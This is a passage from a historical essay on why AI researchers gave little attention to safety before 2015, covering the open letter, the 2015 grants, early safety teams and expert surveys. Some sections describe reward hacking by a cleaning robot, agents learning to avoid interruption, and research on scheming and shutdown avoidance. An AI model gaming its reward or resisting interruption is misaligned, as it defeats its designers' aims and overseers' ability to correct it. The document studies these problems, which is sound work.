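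Rutherford's mistake shows that an eminent sceptic can be wrong, but eminent AI enthusiasts had been wrong too, so his example doesn't show how likely AI was to succeed. The argument doesn't require a high probability of success, but it does require that the research be cheap and have some chance of working. A homeowner knows roughly what an insurance policy will pay after a fire, whereas nobody knew whether work done in 2015 would help with machines built decades later. The argument is therefore convincing for spending a few million dollars a year, but much less so for a large change in what the field did.

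### What a signature meant

Someone could sign the Future of Life Institute's letter without accepting any of the long-term half of the priorities document, which the letter recommends only as a source of examples. The letter is about 400 words long. Its main claims are that AI is progressing steadily and will probably affect society more, that research on making it "robust and beneficial" is important and timely, and that people could start on some of that research now. It doesn't mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control, and its strongest warning is about "potential pitfalls". The words "safety", "risk" and "danger" don't appear in it, although Musk summarized it as saying that AI safety is important.

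The letter was mild enough that Yudkowsky and the head of Facebook's AI laboratory could both sign it, so little can be inferred from their agreement about the questions on which researchers differed. Someone worried about unemployment or self-driving cars had as much reason to sign as someone worried about an intelligence explosion.

The number of signers is even less informative than the names. It rose from over 70 to nearly 7,000 by the time *AI Magazine* went to press, and has since passed 11,000. The signers came to include people who described themselves as artists, film-makers and health-care professionals. The first hundred or so names are better evidence about AI researchers than the thousands that followed.

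Journalists read far more into the letter. Littman (2015), an AI researcher at Brown University, complained of "harrowing headlines", such as one about an ominous warning from top scientists. He thought machines would probably never enslave humanity. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* called the letter and the priorities document remarkably even-handed and blamed the press for the alarm.

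GiveWell, Karnofsky's organisation, wrote in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (August 2015) that before the letter, mainstream computer scientists had paid limited attention to these risks, apart from some discussions that GiveWell found unconvincing. Its staff had looked for a sophisticated argument that the risks weren't worth preparing for. They had spoken to senior computer scientists, including Russell, Dietterich and Mitchell, and had gone to San Juan. They came away thinking that many critics were attacking stories about conscious machines with hostile emotions and ignoring machines that faithfully pursue a badly specified objective. Samuel had done much the same 55 years earlier, when he answered Wiener's example of the genie but not his example of the war game.

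GiveWell said it didn't know whether the signers meant to support research on loss of control, but it argued that there was reason for concern either way. If they did, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they didn't, they had signed a letter that linked to such research without looking into it or publicly disagreeing, and the people best placed to examine the question might be failing to do so.

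GiveWell was comparing both cases with a third, in which experts had studied the problem and found good reasons to dismiss it. That is why it would have ended up more concerned in either case, though this makes the argument look rigged. An outsider in 2014 could reasonably have taken the field's silence as a sign that experts had found such reasons. A careless signature would be evidence against that assumption, and it could justify some preparation even if it wasn't evidence that disaster was more likely.

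However, GiveWell left out signers who had thought about loss of control, considered it unlikely, and signed anyway. Dietterich and Horvitz, who doubted there would be an intelligence explosion, roughly fit this description. GiveWell's staff weren't neutral, since Luke Muehlhauser had joined them from MIRI. They called their review a "shallow overview" and conceded that the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, so later researchers might make any early work redundant.

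### Thirty-seven grants from 300 applications

The institute invited proposals soon after Musk's gift. About 300 researchers and groups applied for $105 million in total. On 1 July 2015 the institute announced awards to 37 of them (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). It said the awards totalled $7.1 million, but the individual awards in its annual report add up to $6.7 million. It held back the remaining $4 million of Musk's money for whatever looked most promising later. A selection of the awards shows how varied they were.

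| Recipient | Subject | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | A joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI strategy and policy | $1,500,000 |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Aligning machines' values with people's | $342,727 |
| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | Mathematical models of machines that accept correction | $250,000 |
| Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | Systems that notice when a situation is unfamiliar | $200,000 |
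| Daniel Weld, Washington | Planners that avoid harmful side effects | $200,000 |
| Heather Roff, Denver | Human control over autonomous weapons | $136,918 |
| Long Ouyang, Theiss Research | Software that works out what a user meant | $99,750 |
| Paul Christiano, Berkeley | Machines that do what a human overseer would have done | $50,000 |

The page for the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* has summaries of many of the projects. Weld returned to the problem he and Etzioni had defined in 1994, this time for planners that handle uncertainty. Ouyang studied software that writes programs from a user's description. If somebody asks such software for a word that starts with the letter a, it may return just "a", which satisfies the request but is useless. This is a harmless example of a misspecified objective. Ouyang hoped to fix the problem by modelling how people choose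 their examples.

Christiano wanted a middle course between a machine that needs a person's approval for every decision and one that pursues its goal unsupervised. His machine would predict what its operator would have done and do that. It could work quickly, but a wrong prediction might do harm, and an operator can't guide decisions that are too complicated to follow. Fallenstein's group compared its simplified models to those of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out the equation for a rocket's motion in 1903, long before anyone could build a rocket that reached space.

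Most of the money went to AI safety in the broad sense, or to economics and law. At least seven grants, totalling $2.25 million, or a third of the money, were explicitly about machines at least as capable as people. Two-thirds of that sum paid for the Oxford and Cambridge centre. Russell's project, Christiano's and two smaller ones on learning human values could reasonably count too, which would raise the share to 43%.

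The terms of the competition affected what the institute could fund. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that Musk's contribution to this round was capped at $6 million, split equally over three years. Open Philanthropy, then closely tied to GiveWell, added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. The organisers told finalists that requests below $100,000 had a better chance. Several applicants considered withdrawing because the sums no longer seemed worth the effort, and some strong proposals from leading institutions disappeared between rounds. GiveWell suspected this was one reason deep learning, the fastest-moving part of AI, was under-represented among the winners.

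### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Deep learning researchers got their own agenda in June 2016, when Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper is about accidents, meaning unintended harm from poorly designed machine learning systems. Amodei and colleagues sorted its five problems by where the designer went wrong, and illustrated each with the same office cleaning robot.

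In the first two problems, the designer has given the robot the wrong objective. The robot may cause side effects, such as the broken vase. It may also turn to reward hacking, scoring well in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can switch off its camera or cover the mess with something it can't see through.

Scalable oversight is the problem of getting a system to behave well when its designer can recognise good behaviour but finds it impractical to check often. For example, a cleaning robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone. It could ask people whether they have lost anything, but it can't ask about every object on the floor, so it has to learn the difference from a few answers.

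The last two problems, safe exploration and distributional shift, can arise even when the objective is right. Safe exploration concerns robots that learn by trial and error. Such a robot should try different ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Distributional shift occurs when a robot is trained in one place and used in another, where it may behave badly. A robot that learned on factory floors may use harsh chemicals in an office, and it may be just as confident as before.

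Some of these problems were already known and had only been presented in a new way. Russell and Norvig's textbook, for instance, had described reward hacking in its vacuum cleaner example. The main advance over the priorities document was that Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments for each problem. One was to train a speech recogniser on standard recordings and then test it on noisy or accented speech. Existing systems made more mistakes on such speech and usually remained overconfident. A system that lowered its confidence when it was likely to be wrong would be progress, and a student could start building one immediately. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the paper's authors, had urged MIRI to offer problems of this kind.

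*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also kept its distance from the earlier debate, saying that accidents could be discussed productively without invoking superintelligent agents, and that invoking them could lead to needless speculation. Olah's post announcing the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), described most previous discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative". Yet the paper's five problems were expected to matter more as machines became more capable, so it also offered a way to work on AI safety in the narrow sense without having to defend it.

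"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites the open letter and the priorities document only in its list of earlier calls for research. Amodei and colleagues credited informal posts by two of them as inspiration. The group did, however, have personal connections to the letter and its grants. Steinhardt and Christiano had both attended the San Juan conference and received grants, and Amodei had served on the panel that reviewed the applications. Four of the group were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy, as Karnofsky mentioned when he welcomed the paper.

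### The first safety teams

DeepMind was the first large AI company with a group for this work, though the date it started the group is uncertain. In June 2016 Laurent Orseau of DeepMind co-wrote a paper on "safely interruptible" agents, according to Timelines' *Timeline of DeepMind*. A program that learns from reward may receive less of it when people interrupt the program, and so learn to avoid interruptions. The paper gives conditions under which the program won't learn this. By the end of the year DeepMind had hired three more safety researchers. Business Insider noted that one of them, Viktoriya Krakovna, was a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Another, Jan Leike, was a research associate at FHI.

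The letter probably didn't create DeepMind's interest. Hassabis had spoken at an FHI event in 2011, and Orseau had been publishing on how an agent should reason about itself as part of its environment since at least 2012. The letter and the conference may have made it easier to hire people and to explain the group to colleagues.

At OpenAI, "team" is a generous word for what in 2016 was probably Christiano and part of Amodei's time.

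Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI opened on 29 August 2016 under Russell, with colleagues at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan. It planned to study how machines could learn human values, partly through inverse reinforcement learning. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) records a grant of $5,555,550 over five years, about sixteen times Russell's 2015 award from the Future of Life Institute. Russell also had about $280,000 from the American military research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from a British charity, the Leverhulme Trust, but he had already committed most of this money or soon would. He didn't plan to announce a centre without substantial new funds. The 2015 grant therefore helped Russell's research but didn't pay for the centre.

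### What the letter and grants caused

Much of the work that followed the letter had begun before it. Bostrom's book, most of the MIRI reports cited in the priorities document and Horvitz's plan for a hundred-year study date from 2014. If Selman was right that progress in machine perception had changed researchers' minds, the letter was partly a result of that change.

Musk's gift is the most likely effect of the letter, since he gave the signatures as his reason. But he was already worried about AI, had advised the Cambridge centre and had spoken at the conference, so he might have given the money anyway. The statement also came from the institute receiving the $10 million, which had an incentive to present the gift as a response to the scientists. The signatures probably affected where the money went more than whether he gave it. A donor who had heard only from Bostrom and Yudkowsky might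 have funded FHI and MIRI, whereas most of the 37 awards went to university researchers through a competition with expert reviewers.

The best evidence on the grants is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). Its judgements rely partly on Daniel Dewey, who had co-written the priorities document and helped run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy. He had reasons to be generous, so the review's modest conclusions are more believable.

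Dewey thought that four of the projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and that nine more were promising and would probably not have happened without the competition. Eight grants went to people and organisations in the effective altruism movement, which uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. Dewey thought these recipients would have been somewhat likely to do similar work anyway, as would the recipients for at least some of the six projects on policy and strategy. Dewey had not evaluated any project in depth and had little confidence in these figures.

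Grant holders had reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or attended 87 workshops, including Steinhardt's at ICML in 2016. But it is unclear from the count how many of those papers resulted from the grants. Open Philanthropy had become more worried about proposals that were nominally about safety but in practice continued work the researchers would have done anyway. It was also surprised by how little the projects cost. Many averaged about $60,000 a year, less than it expected a single graduate student to cost, so their leaders presumably had other funding and other plans.

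Researchers who relabel their work as safety research don't add to the total, though they may come to see the work differently and tell their students about it. Open Philanthropy listed such effects, including the subject's perceived legitimacy, among the benefits, but couldn't say how large they were.

A programme director at the National Science Foundation also contacted Russell, partly because of the letter. Russell argued that a call for proposals on intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves should include language like that of the institute's competition. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like Russell might have more influence over government funders than it had thought.

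## Why AI researchers gave safety so little attention

Between 1960 and 2009, AI researchers heard about safety from a famous mathematician, two colleagues and a panel of the field's leaders, and each time little research followed. People have offered five explanations: advanced AI seemed far away, there was nothing definite to work on, the topic was bad for a researcher's reputation, the field rewarded performance, and safety was the job of whoever put a system to use. The history should look different depending on which of these was the main reason.

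| Explanation | What the history should then show |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI seemed distant | Interest in control rises and falls with expectations of progress |
| There was nothing definite to work on | Researchers take up a well-defined problem once somebody supplies one |
| The topic was bad for a reputation | People worry in private, stay silent in public, and suffer if they speak up |
| Funders, reviewers and benchmarks rewarded performance | Safety work thrives where it also makes systems perform better, and rarely elsewhere |
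| Safety was the deployer's job | Engineers in industry do the safety work, and AI researchers do little |

### How far away advanced AI seemed

In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked four groups when they expected a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists each group's median estimates of the year by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine existing.

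| Group | Response rate | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| People at conferences on human-level AI | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Members of the Greek AI society | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |

These are poor samples. According to Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller had organised the philosophy conference, and its 88 participants got the questions more than a year after it ended. People who chose to attend a conference on human-level AI were the most likely to answer. The most cited authors are the most useful group, but only 29 of them replied.

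The answers from those 29 make it harder to assess whether researchers neglected safety because advanced AI seemed distant. The median answer gave even odds by 2040, about 27 years away, which was long enough for many senior researchers to leave the problem to their successors. But it also gave a 10% chance by 2022, less than ten years away, and anyone who took that estimate seriously had a reason to start work. Perhaps the respondents had never considered how soon it might arrive until they filled in the questionnaire.

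Oren Etzioni, co-author of the 1994 call to arms, thought Bostrom's polls were misleading and ran his own in March 2016. He asked 193 AAAI fellows, senior researchers whom the society had honoured, when they expected superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports 80 replies. Of those who replied, none expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% said it would never happen.

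The two polls conflict less than Etzioni suggested. He asked about superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people, which would presumably come after AI that only matched them. In 2016, someone could without contradiction give a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and expect superintelligence to take more than 25 years, arriving after 2041.

Stuart Russell was among the majority of fellows who chose "more than 25 years", but he still thought the problem urgent. He and Allan Dafoe replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the case for early work did not depend on AI being imminent. A long forecast leads to neglect only if people also assume that preparation can wait.

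The explanation that advanced AI seemed far off fits the later history well. Slow progress reassured the 2009 panel, Selman thought faster progress had changed his colleagues' minds by 2015, and safety's share of conference papers jumped after chatbots reached the public.

The belief that advanced AI was far off is a poor explanation for the neglect of safety in the 1960s. If forecasts like Simon and Newell's or Good's were right, researchers then had more reason to study control than the 2009 panel did, but they did even less about it. (The explanation does fit Samuel, who thought an independent machine wildly improbable.) That belief also can't explain the weak response to Weld and Etzioni, because their softbots already ran on ordinary Unix computers.

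### A definite problem with few takers

The 1994 paper is the best test of whether researchers lacked definite problems to work on. Besides a definition and an algorithm, Weld and Etzioni listed open questions. They asked how an agent could weigh one harm against another without heavy computation, and what could be guaranteed about its use of resources. For the second question, they suggested a notation in which a user would tag a valuable resource `min-consume`, requiring the agent to use as little of it as possible.

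Weld and Etzioni also pointed readers to earlier work they could build on, including a 1988 thesis on conflicts between goals and a 1992 paper on plans for cleaning up. A doctoral student could have started on any of this immediately. Yet Pynadath and Tambe published their response seven years later, and only a small group of researchers ever took up the call.

A well-defined problem was therefore not enough to draw researchers to safety. But this is only one case, and its timing was unlucky. From about the mid-1990s, much of the field was moving from hand-written descriptions of the world to statistical learning, so a student choosing a topic in 1996 might have avoided classical planning for reasons unrelated to safety.

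Like "The First Law of Robotics" (1994), Ng and Russell's "Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2000) supplied a definition, some algorithms and an unsolved difficulty, but many more researchers followed it up. Ng and Russell's method raised the prospect of programs that could learn skills from examples, whereas a software agent that obeyed the earlier paper's `dont-disturb` constraint did the same job as before, perhaps more slowly, and sometimes refused to do it.

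The lack of definite problems better explains the neglect of AI safety in the narrow sense. Wiener and Good gave researchers nothing to calculate, and MIRI had no list of its research problems until late 2011. But the neglect also partly caused this lack. Problems become definite because people spend years defining them, as spam researchers did with attacks on classifiers, and almost nobody was doing this for the problem of controlling highly capable machines.

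### Winters, killer robots and Mars

Warning that machines may escape control means predicting very capable machines, and such predictions had embarrassed the field twice. Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) recounts that a 1973 report for the British government found that no part of AI had produced "the major impact that was then promised". Expert systems disappointed their buyers in the 1980s, and by 1990 Russell's AI course at Berkeley had 25 students. The course had more than 900 when he wrote the book.

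These winters plausibly made researchers wary of talking about human-level AI. But Russell says that both times the machines "just weren't smart enough", so researchers set out to make them smarter, this time with more mathematics. On that account, the winters could have kept people away from safety even if nobody feared for their reputation, because capability was plainly the unsolved problem. The winters can't explain the response to Wiener in 1960 or Good in 1965, since both men wrote before the first one.

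Science fiction also embarrassed AI researchers, and both Bengio and the 2009 panel blamed it for public alarm. However, the association with science fiction did little harm to work that came with an algorithm. Weld and Etzioni named their publicly funded paper after a law from a science fiction story, and the field's main American conference still accepted it.

The best-known example of a leading researcher making AI safety sound silly is Andrew Ng's comparison of it to overpopulation on Mars. Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the comparison in a 2015 interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said he saw no "realistic path" from the systems people were building to the ones they feared. *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* quotes a longer extract, in which he allowed that overpopulation on Mars might be a pressing problem in hundreds of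 years, but said "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

He repeated the comparison at a conference in San Francisco (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) also reported it, along with his complaint that hype about evil AI was covering up the more serious issue of lost jobs.

A student who heard this from Ng would probably have concluded that the topic was faintly ridiculous. But Ng's reasons were that the danger was distant and that nobody could yet do useful work on it, and he could have held both views even if nobody in the field laughed at the subject. He was also talking about machines that turn evil or become sentient, which describes neither a softbot that deletes the wrong file nor Wiener's war-game machine. His remarks are weak evidence about what kept researchers quiet in 1995, because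 he made them after the open letter, when newspapers were running many stories about killer robots.

Sociologists have studied how researchers learn to avoid a topic. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) describes interviews that Joanna Kempner and others conducted with 41 scientists at prestigious American universities, in fields such as neuroscience, microbiology and sociology. The scientists knew well what they could not study, though few of the limits were written rules. They had usually learned these limits when critics attacked their own work or that of a colleague, who became a "cautionary tale". Some who worked with animals chose mice or flies over monkeys to avoid threats from activists.

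AI before 2015 has no obvious cautionary tale of this kind. Etzioni went on to run a large research institute, the Allen Institute for AI, and he, Tambe and Spears all sat on the 2009 panel. But they had worked on safety in the broad sense. Most people working on it in the narrow sense were outside computer science and had no standing there to lose. Researchers who quietly dropped the subject would have left no trace, so only interviews like Kempner's could show how many there were.

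### What the field rewarded

Researchers who cared only about performance had a reason to do the older work that Russell and others now count as safety research. Reward shaping without the usual bugs got the bicycle to its goal, inverse reinforcement learning might let machines pick up skills, and resistance to disguised spam improved spam filters. Weld and Etzioni's constraints offered no such benefit, and a program that obeyed them could do worse on a test that scored only the task. We would expect this pattern if researchers mostly pursued what their field rewarded.

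The most detailed independent evidence about those rewards comes from Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of 100 of the most cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and noted, sentence by sentence, every quality presented as desirable. They also recorded how each paper justified its project, whether it mentioned possible harm, and who employed and funded its authors.

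Performance, which includes accuracy and beating the best previous result, appeared as a value in 96 of the 100 papers, generalisation (good performance on new data or tasks) in 89, efficiency in 84 and novelty in 77. Only 4 papers rigorously connected the project to a social need, and 68 mentioned no such need. One paper discussed possible harm from the work, another mentioned it briefly, and the other 98 didn't mention it. Birhane and colleagues also noticed that authors used words such as "progress" and "improvement" to mean higher accuracy, when these words could equally have meant safer systems.

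"The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research" reports that 24% of the papers it studied from 2008 and 2009 had an author at a company, compared with 55% ten years later. The share with an author at a big technology company such as Google or Microsoft rose from 13% to 47%, and the share with any tie to a company, through authors or funding, rose from 45% to 79%. Corporate influence was therefore already considerable before 2015. But most of the earlier papers had no author from industry, and only two papers across both periods mentioned harm, so university researchers don't seem to have written much about it either.

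The study has several weaknesses as evidence about neglect. Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose influential papers, which may not be typical. Two readers checked 40% of them and, after correcting for chance, agreed only moderately on which values a paper expressed. The researchers gave no separate figures for values in the earlier papers. They trained simple classifiers on their labels and found signs that talk of performance had become more common at NeurIPS since 1987, but warned readers to treat this with caution.

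The 98% figure also doesn't measure how much safety research there was. Birhane and colleagues quote some sentences from papers on making classifiers resist attack, which is AI safety in the broad sense. Such a paper could easily be among the 98%, since researchers can study attacks without discussing any harm their own work might do.

The most important gap is that the sample included only papers that had succeeded. Engineers of all kinds like to report that their methods work, so the high score for performance isn't surprising. To show that the field's rewards held safety back, someone would have to find out what happened to papers and proposals with other priorities. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends this kind of study to more of computer science, but leaves to future work whether a paper's values are related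 to its citations or funding.

There is better evidence that a benchmark could redirect the field. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) examines the usual story that deep learning rose because it won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Dotan and Milli argue that researchers organise their work around types of model, and that values help determine which type prevails. No contest in 2012 ranked agents by how little damage they did. Dotan also co-authored Birhane's study, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

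Rewards help explain what researchers chose to work on. Institutions gave them little reason to follow Weld and Etzioni, although none stopped them from doing so.

### Somebody else's job

Researchers may also have assumed that safety was the responsibility of whoever used their methods in a car or a hospital. Birhane and colleagues list related views they had heard in conversation: that long-term effects are too hard to predict, that social effects are outside a researcher's expertise, and that critics should blame people who deploy systems with bad data. They add that hardly anyone defends such views in print, which makes it hard to know how many researchers held them before 2015.

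AI researchers could have left safety to people in other fields who were already working on it. Nancy Leveson had surveyed software safety in 1986, and Weld and Etzioni asked how the safety of agents related to it. Much of the older safety engineering that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite also came from outside AI. This makes the explanation somewhat plausible for AI safety in the broad sense. It also fits the fact that highly cited papers hardly mention harm, but so does every other explanation.

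The idea that safety could be left to deployers fails for safety in the narrow sense, because nobody was deploying highly capable machines before 2015. A misspecified objective is also hard to leave to the user, because it may be built into the design. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" will deal with the risks of AI. Russell replied that such a culture consists of people pointing out how things might fail.

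### Russell's question and his textbook

Russell's explanation is that researchers avoided asking what would happen if they succeeded. In *Human Compatible*, he traces the question to David Lodge's novel *Small World*, which he read after moving to Berkeley in the 1980s. In the novel, a young literary theorist asks a panel of famous critics what follows if everyone agrees with them. The question dismays the critics, because they had been more interested in winning arguments. Russell thought AI's leaders had given "little or no consideration" to a similar question.

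Russell's textbook did raise the question. The first edition, published in 1995, ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" Russell recalls that it mentioned good and bad outcomes and reached no firm conclusion, and in *Defining Intelligence* he describes his view in 1994 as fairly balanced. The third edition, published in 2010, had a few pages on the risks. By the fourth edition, in 2020, the first chapter explained the danger of a badly chosen objective.

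The fourth edition also turned part of the problem into an exercise. A robot, Robbie, is considering booking an expensive hotel room for Harriet and doesn't know how much she would like it. Let u be the value of the booking to her, and P(u) the probability Robbie gives to each value. If he books at once, the expected value is

∫ P(u) u du, taken over all values of u.

If Robbie asks first, Harriet lets him go ahead when u is positive and switches him off when u is negative, and switching him off has a value of zero. The expected value of asking is therefore the same integral taken only over positive values of u, which can't be smaller because it leaves out only losses. Suppose Robbie thinks the room is equally likely to be worth 60 or −40 to her. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, and asking first is worth 30. A robot that is unsure what people want therefore has a reason to let them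 switch it off, at least if they know what they want and asking has no downside.

Any AI researcher in 1995 could have done this calculation about the off switch, but nobody in the field thought it was worth doing. Although such problems always look easier once somebody has posed them, this counts against the idea that researchers ignored the narrow problem because it was too vague to study.

Russell's own career shows that knowing the question was not enough to make safety a priority. He had it in mind for more than 20 years and included it at the end of a widely used textbook. He and Ng developed a method for inferring people's goals but did not present it as a way to control machines. Russell says he was convinced only by 2013 that the issue belonged in the mainstream and might be the most important one facing humanity. Deep learning was making rapid progress by then, though he doesn't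 give that as his reason.

Russell thinks his colleagues moved from avoiding the question to denying there was a problem. He quotes Etzioni comparing the fear of killer robots to weavers throwing their shoes into looms. He also quotes the 2016 report of Stanford's hundred-year study, which said superhuman robots were not "on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell finds this astonishing from people whose field has always aimed at such machines, and he suspects tribalism, an instinct to defend AI against what looks like an attack.

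Tribalism may explain some of what researchers said in public, but it isn't needed to explain the view itself. A quarter of the fellows who answered Etzioni's questionnaire in the same year said superintelligence would never come, and they were answering a colleague, not the press. Etzioni also argues in *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy", which is close to Karnofsky's point about tools. Before 2009 few researchers had noticed much criticism to defend themselves against, so tribalism can't explain most of the neglect.

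### Whether safety was "undone science"

Frickel and colleagues use "undone science" to mean research that social movements or other civic groups want but that goes unfunded or ignored because the institutions with money have no reason to pay for it. They argue that industrial and political elites set the agenda for public and private funders, so research tends to serve privileged groups, though they acknowledge exceptions.

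In one of their cases, environmental groups wanted regulators to presume that all the many thousands of industrial chemicals containing chlorine were dangerous. Officials in the United States and Canada instead tested them one by one, a process the critics thought could never be finished. Meanwhile, the industry had spent a century developing products that used chlorine, and chemists had done much less to find alternatives.

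AI safety in the narrow sense fits the description. MIRI and FHI had identified research they considered vital, and almost no ordinary funders were paying for it. MIRI may have noticed the resemblance, since it interviewed the sociologist in July 2014 for *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*. The chlorine case also resembles Russell's complaint about the standard model, that researchers had spent decades on machines that pursue a fixed objective and very little time on machines designed to act under uncertainty about their objectives.

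"Undone science" is a fair name for what happened to AI safety, but the explanation behind the term fits less well. Research on controlling AI threatened nobody's profits in 1995 or 2009, so companies had no reason to suppress it. Its supporters weren't powerless either, since they included Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and later Elon Musk. Hess, in a later book also called *Undone Science*, writes about movements trying to change whole industries, whereas MIRI spent most of this period trying to do the research itself. Frickel and colleagues, whose own cases mostly concern health and the environment, didn't claim that their account would hold in every field.

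### Which explanations hold up

The two explanations with the most support are what the field rewarded and how far off human-level machines seemed. The field's rewards explain which kinds of safety work researchers did before 2015 and why so few of them followed Weld and Etzioni. Researchers' belief that human-level machines were far off explains why the 2009 panel felt no urgency about losing control of machines, and why that changed when progress sped up. Neither explanation fully accounts for the 1960s, when some researchers expected human-level machines fairly soon and most had probably never considered how to control them.

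The claim that there was nothing definite to work on is false for AI safety in the broad sense. It is partly true in the narrow sense, but the lack of definite problems was as much a result of the neglect as a cause of it. Concern for reputation probably discouraged some people, though most of the evidence for this is anecdotal or dates from too late a period. The habit of leaving safety to the deployer explains the least of the neglect.

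These explanations also support one another. If researchers think a danger is remote, few of them will spend time turning it into problems that a student can solve. Without such problems, there are no results to publish or benchmarks to win, and a topic without results is easy to mock. All this can happen without anyone weighing the danger and deciding that it is small. That would explain why GiveWell didn't find a sophisticated case against preparing when it looked for one in 2015.

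The change around 2015 is hard to attribute to a single cause. Within about four years, machines learned to recognise images, Russell and other insiders raised concerns about safety, Musk gave $10 million for safety research, and Amodei and colleagues published a list of safety problems with proposed experiments. Each removed a different obstacle, and they came too close together for anyone to measure how much each mattered.

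## Whether the neglect was a mistake

AI researchers could have given safety the right amount of attention even if few of them ever considered how much it deserved. Critics who call the neglect a mistake have to show that the evidence available at the time justified more work. That depends on whether early researchers could have done anything useful, how much time and money it would have taken, and how much of the work would still have mattered once capable machines arrived.

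### Whether there was anything to study

Defenders of the field can argue that early safety researchers would have lacked the systems they needed to study. Engineers learn much of what they know about failure from failed machines. In 1995 nobody had a program that could follow an ordinary request, write software or notice that someone was testing it. A researcher who wanted to make such a program safe would have had to guess how it worked, and would probably have guessed wrong. Karnofsky had this in mind when he compared some of the Singularity Institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet.

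Later research offers a rough test of whether well-informed people in 2015 could foresee what safety researchers would end up studying. In the Future of Life Institute's priorities document of January 2015, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark listed the work they thought worth doing. The 2026 conference dataset contains 2,328 safety papers, which a language model sorted into 17 topics. If the later work was foreseeable, the two lists should look alike. The table matches nine of the topics to the nearest item in the 2015 document, with an assessment of whether anyone could have started on each topic before 2012. The matching is partly a matter of judgement.

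| Topic | Papers | Nearest item in the 2015 document | Possible before 2012? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | How learned concepts carry over to new situations | Only on small networks |
| Alignment training | 457 | Machines that learn people's values | Yes |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | None | Yes |
| Red-teaming | 286 | Secure test-beds | No |
| Safeguards | 199 | Containers and anomaly detection | Not in today's form |
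| Scalable oversight | 164 | Using human judgement where it matters most | Partly |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Secure test-beds | No |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | Machines that avoid being shut down | Only in theory |
| Agent foundations | 27 | Decision theory and self-modifying machines | Yes |

The lists don't match well. Interpretability, the biggest topic, has no heading in the document. The closest thing to it is a proposal to study whether a machine's learned version of a human concept would hold up in radically new contexts, a subject on which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark said little work existed. Red-teaming means trying to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, and in 2015 there was no chatbot worth provoking. Verification, on the other hand, came first among the document's computer science headings, but it isn't one of the 17 topics. (Proofs about ordinary software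 and robots would presumably count as reliability.)

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drew up their list three years after AlexNet, with advice from leading researchers. Someone attempting it in 1995 would surely have done worse. MIRI's record also suggests that it was hard to choose the right problems early. Its work in mathematical logic falls under agent foundations, which accounts for 1.2% of the later papers. Researchers in this area often publish outside the big conferences, and a small topic may still be important, but few people who joined the field later chose to build on MIRI's work.

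The defence is much weaker for alignment training, adversarial robustness and agent foundations, which make up a third of the papers. Alignment training means adjusting a model so that it behaves as people want. Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, one of its precursors, existed by 2000. The priorities document cites a 2005 paper by Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani on preference learning, in which a program works out what somebody values from which of two options they pick. Developers now train chatbots on people's choices between two answers. Attacks on learned classifiers go back to the spam filters of 2004. The document also cites 2010 work on verifying neural networks.

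Interpretability is a harder case. Small neural networks had existed for decades, and anyone could have tried to work out what their parts were doing. Small networks are still useful for this, and the rules Silva used to sort papers count interpretability research on toy models as safety if it gives general insight into how models represent things or reason. But researchers today pick a toy model to explain something puzzling in a large one. Researchers in 1995 had no large models, so they didn't know which puzzles mattered.

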